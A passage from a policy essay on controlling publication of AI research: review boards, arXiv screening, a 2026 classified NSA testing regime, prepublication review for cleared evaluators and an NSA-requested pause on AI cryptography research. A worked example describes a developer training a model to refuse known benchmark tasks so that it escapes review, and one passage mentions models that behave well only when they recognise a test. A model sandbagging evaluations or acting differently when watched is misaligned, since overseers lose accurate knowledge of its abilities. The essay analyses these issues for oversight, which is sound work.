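They also suggested that authors whose work a company withholds could protect their credit by putting a dated copy in an encrypted archive. The authors would publish it when another team reported much the same finding, or after a set time. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the answer later. Authors could also appeal for an exemption by showing that the benefits of publishing, to safety research for example, outweighed the risks. Brundage and Cunningham left over their disagreements.

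Wasil and colleagues saw several weaknesses in their scheme. Researchers might treat the questionnaire as a formality, or use it to justify a decision they had already made. Board members might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper that their bosses wanted to publish. The archive would not fully protect credit, because later papers would probably split their citations between the two teams. Someone would also have to judge whether two findings were similar enough.

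The boards' independence is also a problem, because their members would be employees and would be expected to consider "corporate interests" as well as catastrophic risk. Such a board would be poorly placed to release an embarrassing paper that the company wanted to withhold, though it might stop the company from publishing a dangerous one. Wasil and colleagues thought an outside organisation might eventually run the boards. That would help with embarrassing papers, but companies would have to show their trade secrets to outsiders.

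### Screening 40,000 papers a month

A board inside one company would have a manageable job, much smaller than screening a whole field. OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected each board to fully review between 3 and 10 decisions.

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free server that also covers physics, mathematics and other subjects. arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September. It blamed AI for much of the pressure and limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education (November 2026).

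Skimming all of October's papers would be feasible. At ten minutes each, they would take about 7,000 hours, or roughly 44 people working full-time for a month. False alarms would be the greater problem. Suppose that one paper in 1,000 is dangerous, and that reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous papers and flag 5% of the harmless ones. They would catch about 34 dangerous papers a month and flag about 2,100 harmless ones. If five experts then each spent two hours on every flagged paper, this would take the full-time work of more than 130 people, and about 98% of the papers they read would be harmless.

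Many safety findings would not pass through such a checkpoint, unlike the fission papers that Gregory Breit's committee reviewed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI safety researchers often skip journals and publish their own work, partly because those who expect very powerful AI within a couple of years think formal papers take too long to write. A rule for journals or arXiv would not cover findings posted on a forum.

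AI reviewers could do the first reading at little cost. They might also be better than a busy person at searching earlier work to see how much a paper would add to what attackers can already find. But in the example above, an AI reviewer would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,250 harmless papers for half its warnings to be correct. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in 2019 when it tried to detect text written by GPT-2. It estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and its own detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest model.

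Today's AI is far more capable than that detector, but it would be hard to prove that it is accurate enough. Developers would need many examples of papers that experts agree are dangerous, and even biology journals have flagged only a few dozen. Authors with access to the reviewing model could rewrite a paper until it passed. If every company relied on the same model, they would all miss the same dangers.

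AI could also reduce how long withholding a paper delays others from reproducing its results. Several groups replicated GPT-2 within about six months without much help from AI. If AI systems can now reproduce a withheld result in days, someone else might find it before a two-week review ends.

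## Classified tests of AI models and the duties of a clearance

In June 2026, the White House ordered a new voluntary scheme for classified tests of AI models, with the NSA in the central role. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A safety researcher who wants to work on the classified tests needs a security clearance, and its duties continue long after the job ends.

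### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, giving several agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' advanced cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the director therefore helps to set the standard and judges which models meet it.

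A developer can refuse only some parts of the process:

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a model's cyber abilities | The NSA and other agencies | No |
| Designate it a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | No |
| Share the assessment with developers and researchers | The agencies, "as appropriate" | They have no right to see it |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
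| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | The government and the developer | Yes |

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to these partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that the NSA labels models using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

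The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop, publish or release a model. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Another clause prevents anyone from suing the government under the order, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model would need other legal grounds.

Three days later, Trump signed a related memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it told the NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI. This help could include joint testing and research. The NSA has since renamed the centre the Super Intelligence Security Center, and its web page defines the centre's subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Much AI safety research would fit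 that description.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary part of the scheme around 1 August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that Trump had ordered a classified testing process but had not ordered that the framework be classified. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

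Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Testers must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for release.

The framework exempts open models, which anyone can download. Checking these models before release would be especially valuable, because developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

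Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) argued for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing, without outside oversight, which companies could release their products. The government sent 132 pages that September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

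On 30 October, the government refused to release any of 30 further records, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that the government argued disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials had already discussed the framework with company staff, though those staff may have had clearances.

Of the 30 withheld records on the list, 28 were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest was dated 25 June, about five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently already treating at least one model as covered. The list is better evidence that the scheme was operating than the NSA's public remarks. In late August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased model, according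 to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

In June, officials also told CAISI, the government's civilian testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican who supported the NSA's involvement, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, because open findings help later researchers.

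### Models withdrawn and delayed

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The apparent cause was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

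PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Those defenders included some NSA analysts, who would lose access to Mythos, according to Defense One (2026).

The NSA and several other agencies took part in technical talks about the jailbreak, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and both models were back by 1 July. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

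These were the publicly known cases. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared its methods to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or explain when or why officials had acted. He may have been counting Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose cases were already known. But he also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew, and occasionally slows them, which suggests there were other cases.

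If officials have been rejecting models, the order's statement that it does not require licensing has limited practical effect. A company could refuse a request to delay a model, but might not dare to after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. In June, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models and warned that such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

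VandeHei himself was more approving. He thought the NSA was the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models. He also praised the cooperation between government and companies, which included a request to pause some code-breaking research.

### Arguments for and against secret tests

Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat on. Developers usually want high scores on benchmarks, but a high score on this one can bring government review and delay. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them.

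Suppose a model can complete 60% of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and a score of 50% triggers review. The test has 100 tasks, and the company has seen 40 of them. If the company trains the model to refuse those 40, the model will complete about 36 of the other 60 and escape review with a score of about 36%, although attackers could still use it for nearly everything it could do before. Published tasks can also get into a model's training data by accident, which would raise its score and might make a fairly harmless model look dangerous.

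Publication can help attackers too. A published test built around an unpatched software flaw would reveal the flaw, and detailed results would show which model was best at each kind of attack. Companies may also be more willing to hand over unreleased models if they expect the results to stay private.

All these arguments apply much more to the tasks and detailed results than to the general rules. The Cato Institute (2026) accepted that officials should withhold whatever could help attackers, but saw no reason to hide relatively safe information such as the definition of a covered model. Exam boards similarly publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret.

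Outsiders cannot check a classified test for mistakes. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, noted that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it normally can on federal standards. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute made a similar complaint about the quality and relevance of the benchmarks. Researchers could learn from the failures of IARPA's TrojAI detectors because IARPA published those failures, but they might never hear about similar failures in an NSA benchmark.

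Secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need it. A critic in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected that most staff at AI companies have no clearance. The engineers who must fix a model might therefore not be able to read the full assessment.

The NSA also has some reason to keep quiet. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Defense One, it has used a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills may be slow to tell others how to defend against them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld an assessment for this reason, but the words "as appropriate" would allow it to do so.

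### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models that companies share voluntarily, and publishes much more. In May 2024, it reported results for five models but identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell whose model was most dangerous. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute combined results from many models and disclosed that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested.

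The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, so other researchers can build on its methods. But it keeps many of its test questions private, especially in chemistry and biology, and does not publish working instructions for its most serious jailbreaks. Like American officials, it worries that developers could manipulate a test if they knew all the details.

British openness has limits. The institute considers the companies' interests when deciding what to release, and outsiders cannot tell how many results it withholds. Companies can also keep quiet about its involvement, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, the institute has published general findings for years while keeping its most sensitive tasks secret, so a government can protect test questions without hiding a whole testing programme.

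### Review of what cleared people write

An American evaluator who receives a security clearance takes on a lifelong duty to keep classified information secret, and often a lifelong duty to submit writing for prepublication review. The Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) showed how strictly the government can enforce these duties.

In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon. He had agreed to submit his writing for review but did not submit the book. The government did not claim in court that the book contained any classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, without hearing oral argument, and made him give up everything he earned from it. The majority thought that an author could not safely judge alone what would harm intelligence work. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented,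 arguing that Snepp had kept the secrets his agreement was meant to protect.

Under *Snepp*, an author can be punished for skipping review even if the reviewers would have cut nothing. The Fourth Circuit relied on *Snepp* when it upheld the modern rules in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). The former officials in that case objected that reviewers had too much discretion and no firm deadlines. Similar objections had succeeded for Daniel Bernstein, but he was not bound by a secrecy agreement.

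The CIA's board received a few dozen submissions a year in Snepp's time, the late 1970s, and several thousand a year by the mid-2010s. *Fixing Pre-Publication Review* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the process as "increasingly onerous, internally contradictory, and disruptive". Authors can also face long delays, as Melvin Goodman did when he waited eleven months for the review of one book.

Some of the cuts are hard to defend. When Ali Soufan, a former FBI interrogator, published *The Black Banners* in 2011, the CIA had deleted the words "I" and "me" from his account of questioning a prisoner, along with other text. He sued, and a 2020 edition restored most of the missing text. That same year, a career official at the White House concluded that John Bolton's memoir no longer contained classified information, but a political appointee reviewed it again and disagreed. Bolton, a former national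 security adviser, had become a critic of the president, so his case may reflect politics more than ordinary review.

Danny Stillman's case is closer to an AI evaluator's. Stillman, a physicist who had worked in intelligence at Los Alamos, wrote a book about China's nuclear weapons programme after visiting its laboratories. In 2000, the government refused to clear any of the manuscript. After he sued, it decided that most of the text was harmless and released it, but a judge upheld the remaining cuts in 2007.

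These cases are all disputes that became public. Authors whose work passed quickly had no reason to complain, so the cases cannot show how often reviewers make unjustified cuts.

### An evaluator who finds the same weakness again

Suppose a researcher spends a year testing unreleased models for the NSA and learns that a certain kind of prompt defeats their safeguards. The finding is classified. Two years later, at a university, she uses only public data and no government money to find the same weakness in a model that anyone can download.

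She must first decide whether she has to submit the paper. The NSA's rules cover material in which the author may be using information not approved for release. Every number in her paper is public, but her reason for testing that kind of prompt may not be. If there were 200 plausible kinds of prompt and each took a week to test, someone without inside knowledge would need about 100 weeks on average to find the right one. If she found it in the first week, a reviewer could reasonably suspect that she had remembered the answer. She might not be sure herself whether she had, so after *Snepp* the safe choice is to submit the paper.

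The NSA aims to answer within 25 days but can take longer, particularly if it consults other agencies. If it clears the paper, she has lost about a month. If it asks her to delete a paragraph, the deletion suggests that the paragraph is right, which is the problem Norris Bradbury saw in the Philadelphia bomb book. Her co-authors have no clearance, so even showing them the edited draft could reveal the secret.

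She could appeal within the agency and then go to court. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material, and that judges can check whether officials classified material properly. The ruling would help her if she could prove that her result came entirely from public work. But a former insider may still be barred from repeating public information. In *Wilson v. CIA* (2009), another appeals court let the CIA stop Valerie Plame Wilson, a former officer, from publishing the dates of her early service, although a letter containing them had appeared in the *Congressional Record*.

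Before accepting the clearance, she could ask the NSA to state in writing which subjects it would treat as classified, and keep a dated list of the research ideas she already had. Afterwards, she could let an uncleared colleague choose what to test without her guidance, and save records of every experiment. This evidence would make a wrongful cut easier to challenge. She would still have to wait for the review, while a researcher who had never held a clearance and found the same weakness independently could publish it the same day.

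## The NSA's requested pause on AI cryptography research

In autumn 2026, the NSA asked AI companies to pause AI cryptography research that they were funding themselves. By December, the agency was considering security clearances for people who had never worked for the government. This is the closest known case to a security agency restricting private AI safety research, though most of the public evidence dates from one week, 30 November to 7 December 2026.

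### The weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

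OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, relays cryptographers' guess that the findings concern P-256, an elliptic-curve method that browsers and servers use to set up secure connections. Neither company has confirmed this. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that he had received a briefing but could not share all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Such broad advice reveals little about the findings, but it also leaves organisations unable to tell which systems to replace first.

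NIST's post-quantum standards already offer a remedy. They use different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses do not affect them. But replacing encryption is slow, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027. New encryption also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. As Castro noted, the NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are collecting encrypted material now. Keeping the attack secret may be the only protection left for that material.

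### What is known about the pause

The companies announced the weaknesses publicly, but most of what is known about the pause comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is a Reuters report of 6 December, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* had revealed OpenAI's part a week earlier, and VandeHei described the talks that came before.

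| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies and the Trump administration begin private talks about encryption | Press report, sources unnamed |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One anonymous source |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes almost to a standstill | Two anonymous sources |
| By 30 November | OpenAI's research chief tells staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography | Press report of an internal message |
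| 2 December | The NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum encryption for national security systems | Public announcement |
| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's request | Press report |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce the weaknesses | Public statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports Google's pause and the NSA's proposed rules | Two anonymous sources |

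According to VandeHei, the companies told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had paused, but Reuters' sources said all three had.

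The joint statement does not mention a pause. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The companies may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing routine tests, but they have not publicly explained how they distinguish the two.

OpenAI's instruction also shows how hard it is to separate research that threatens cryptography from research that doesn't. The research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to avoid mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that any such work was to stay "need-to-know". But researchers often cannot tell beforehand which problems those are. In 1981, George Davida raised much the same objection to the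 NSA's voluntary scheme.

### The proposed rules

The NSA has shared proposed rules with AI companies. Reuters described three of them:

- People in the AI industry would need an American security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.

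Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's requests would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) listed the same unanswered questions on 7 December, and Castro was still discussing that day what would happen if the government adopted the rules.

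The missing details matter because a "first look" could mean that the NSA receives a paper a few weeks early and offers advice, much as it did under the voluntary scheme of 1981, or that nobody may publish until the agency agrees. A clearance would restrict researchers more than either, because the holder's duties last for life.

The limits on customers would affect the most people. A cryptographer who has designed a new algorithm might want to use a commercial model to attack it before she publishes. The model could not easily distinguish her from someone planning to attack a bank. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening such safeguards, so the NSA may get part of what it wants without a rule.

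### Withholding findings and stopping research

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought officials were right to decide "who sees what when". *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him giving a technical reason for caution. People who design new algorithms must look for attacks on them, and Altman said many of those attacks could probably be used on older algorithms too. OpenAI also has reason to avoid a quarrel with the administration, which asked it to delay GPT-5.6 in June.

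Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who has worked at Apple and Cloudflare, made a narrower case for secrecy. According to 凤凰网, he accepted that other researchers might be able to reproduce the findings with existing AI, but thought temporary secrecy could still give defenders time to reduce the harm. Bruce Schneier, who had publicised the Dual_EC_DRBG warning in 2007, wanted disclosure. He expected others to reproduce the results soon with unrestricted AI, and thought someone might already have.

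Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies shared this concern about national security, so Altman does not speak for the whole industry.

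Sullivan was defending secrecy about a finding that already exists, but the NSA also asked companies to stop looking for new ones. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, distinguished secrecy from stopping research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and considered responsible disclosure essential, but opposed slowing discovery itself. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused their own research.

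Her distinction is useful because a pause can use up the warning that early discovery provides. Suppose an American company would find a flaw L months before a foreign rival. If it finds the flaw and tells defenders privately, they have L months to prepare. If it pauses for T months first, they have only L − T. Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI vary widely:

| Estimated lag | Warning left after a two-month pause | Warning left after a six-month pause |
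|---|---|---|
| 90 days, from one of Reuters' sources | About 1 month | None, and the rival is about 3 months ahead |
| 6 to 9 months, from the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter | 4 to 7 months | 0 to 3 months |
| About 12 months, from Mowshowitz | About 10 months | About 6 months |

This calculation assumes that the rival searches just as hard and gets no help from theft. If Chinese spies would have stolen the finding within weeks, as some officials feared, a pause would sacrifice little warning and might keep the flaw hidden for longer. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on how well the companies can guard their results. If they guard them badly, though, the models are also at risk, and a thief who took one could use it to do the cryptography research later.

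Mowshowitz thought a pause by the three leading companies would gain between a few months and a year or two. He supported letting the government decide, but pointed out that AI models would keep improving during a pause. When someone resumes the research, several systems might break in quick succession, and defenders would not know beforehand which ones.

### The costs alleged so far

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. That is already about as long as the 60 days the NSF's special clause allowed for a decision on Leonard Adleman's results in 1980. But Adleman could keep working until he found something sensitive, whereas the 2026 pause stopped the research itself.

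Reuters' sources also said cryptographers and AI researchers at the companies were frustrated. One said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. If the rules take effect, companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve important research for Americans. A cryptographer who lost access would still remember the main idea and could take a job abroad, so the rules might do more to help a foreign laboratory than to protect the secret.

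These drawbacks are plausible but poorly documented. The sources may oppose the rules, and nobody outside the companies knows what the researchers would have found in those two months. The benefits are equally hard to check.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic handled another set of cryptographic findings, on lattice cryptography, more openly. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of certain problems about many-dimensional grids of points and underlies several post-quantum standards. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Anthropic privately showed the results to several cryptographers in November and published them on 30 November.

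The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of respected cryptographers, published its own assessment, which found that the proposed attack would need more computation than known attacks and so posed no practical threat to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. Outsiders could check this assessment against the papers, which they could not do with an NSA review of the withheld findings. Anthropic published the papers during its reported pause, so the pause evidently did not cover all of its cryptography findings.

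The review went less smoothly in public. On 26 November, *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and someone drew attention to the review group's new website, which listed its members and promised a statement. People took the group's existence as a sign of disaster. This was an attention hazard, as in the *Spycatcher* case. The lattice findings turned out to be harmless, so the episode does not show whether independent experts could keep a dangerous result quiet.

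### What law could compel review

The companies apparently paused because the NSA asked them to, so no court has had to decide whether the NSA could have ordered the pause. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined what would happen if the government tried to classify private AI research. They considered classification sound policy for dangerous work but concluded that no agency currently has the power to impose it.

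The first obstacle is legal authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct supplies and collect information for national defence, but Mark and Scher thought it a poor basis for restricting research because Congress wrote it to secure supplies. Its information-gathering powers might better support a requirement to report findings than a ban on publishing them, though that reading is also untested.

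The second obstacle is free speech. A government ban on publication is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the leaked documents. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and they doubted that speculative AI risks would meet that test.

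The government might have a stronger case for blocking publication of a specific flaw in encryption, because officials could show a judge the flaw, name the systems it affects and estimate how long an attacker would need to exploit it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that their findings are not an immediate threat to the public, which would weaken that case. A rule covering the whole field would be even harder to justify, since it would also restrict results that nobody had found yet.

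Courts tolerate licensing schemes more readily than outright bans. According to Mark and Scher, a scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government must justify each refusal. The appeals panel in Daniel Bernstein's case faulted the 1990s encryption rules on several of these points. The limits on customers might be easier to defend, because courts have often let the government regulate what software does even when they accept that code is a form of speech. Research inside a company may also receive less protection than academic research.

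Congress could remove the first obstacle with a new law. Mark and Scher would model it on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created. They acknowledged that a similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce, because people can share AI research and begin developing AI on their own computers. The restricted subject would also be harder to define. A physicist usually knows when a calculation concerns a bomb, but it may take years to discover that work on an abstract problem in number theory threatens encryption.

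Formal rules could also arrive too late. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. These stages can total seven or eight months, which is longer than some estimates of China's lag, and writing the rule and answering the comments takes additional time. Rules on military matters or emergencies can skip the comment stage.

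The government may not need a new law if the companies cooperate. A company could require security clearances for work on cryptography, which would give the NSA a contractual right of review that courts could enforce as strictly as in *Snepp v. United States*. Companies may also treat a government request much like an order because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June.

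### Findings about AI systems themselves

The case for secrecy is unusually strong in encryption. An attacker could use a flaw to read other people's messages, the same algorithms protect much of the internet, and defenders know what to replace a broken algorithm with. The NSA has a conflict of interest, but it also has decades of expertise in the subject.

The case for secrecy is weaker for many findings about how AI systems behave than for findings in cryptography. Suppose researchers discover that a model acts well only when it recognises a test. A criminal would gain little from knowing this, but every developer of a similar model would need to know. There may be no established remedy, and secrecy would delay one by limiting how many people could study the problem. The NSA also has less of an advantage here, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities.

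A reliable way to switch off a model's safeguards resembles an encryption flaw because an attacker can use it directly. In both cases, it makes sense to delay publication briefly while developers prepare a fix. But the delay needed to fix encryption could be far longer than a company needs to fix models on its own servers, and it could do nothing to protect models that people have already downloaded.

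The pause affects AI safety research most directly through tests for dangerous abilities. A company that wants to know whether its next model could break encryption has to let the model try. If the NSA's request covers such tests, the company might release a model without knowing what it can do, or rely on classified tests whose full results its own engineers may not see. Limits on customers could also keep independent researchers from checking a company's claims about its models.

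Some people want clearances to cover much more than cryptography. Mowshowitz quoted Evan Miyazono, who said he would believe that Washington understood AI when it required clearances for any research on making AI more capable. The NSA's reported proposals are narrower, and none mentions research on how AI systems behave. If the government extended them to all capabilities research, safety researchers would find it hard to stay outside the rules, because the same experiment often shows both what a model can do and whether people can control it.
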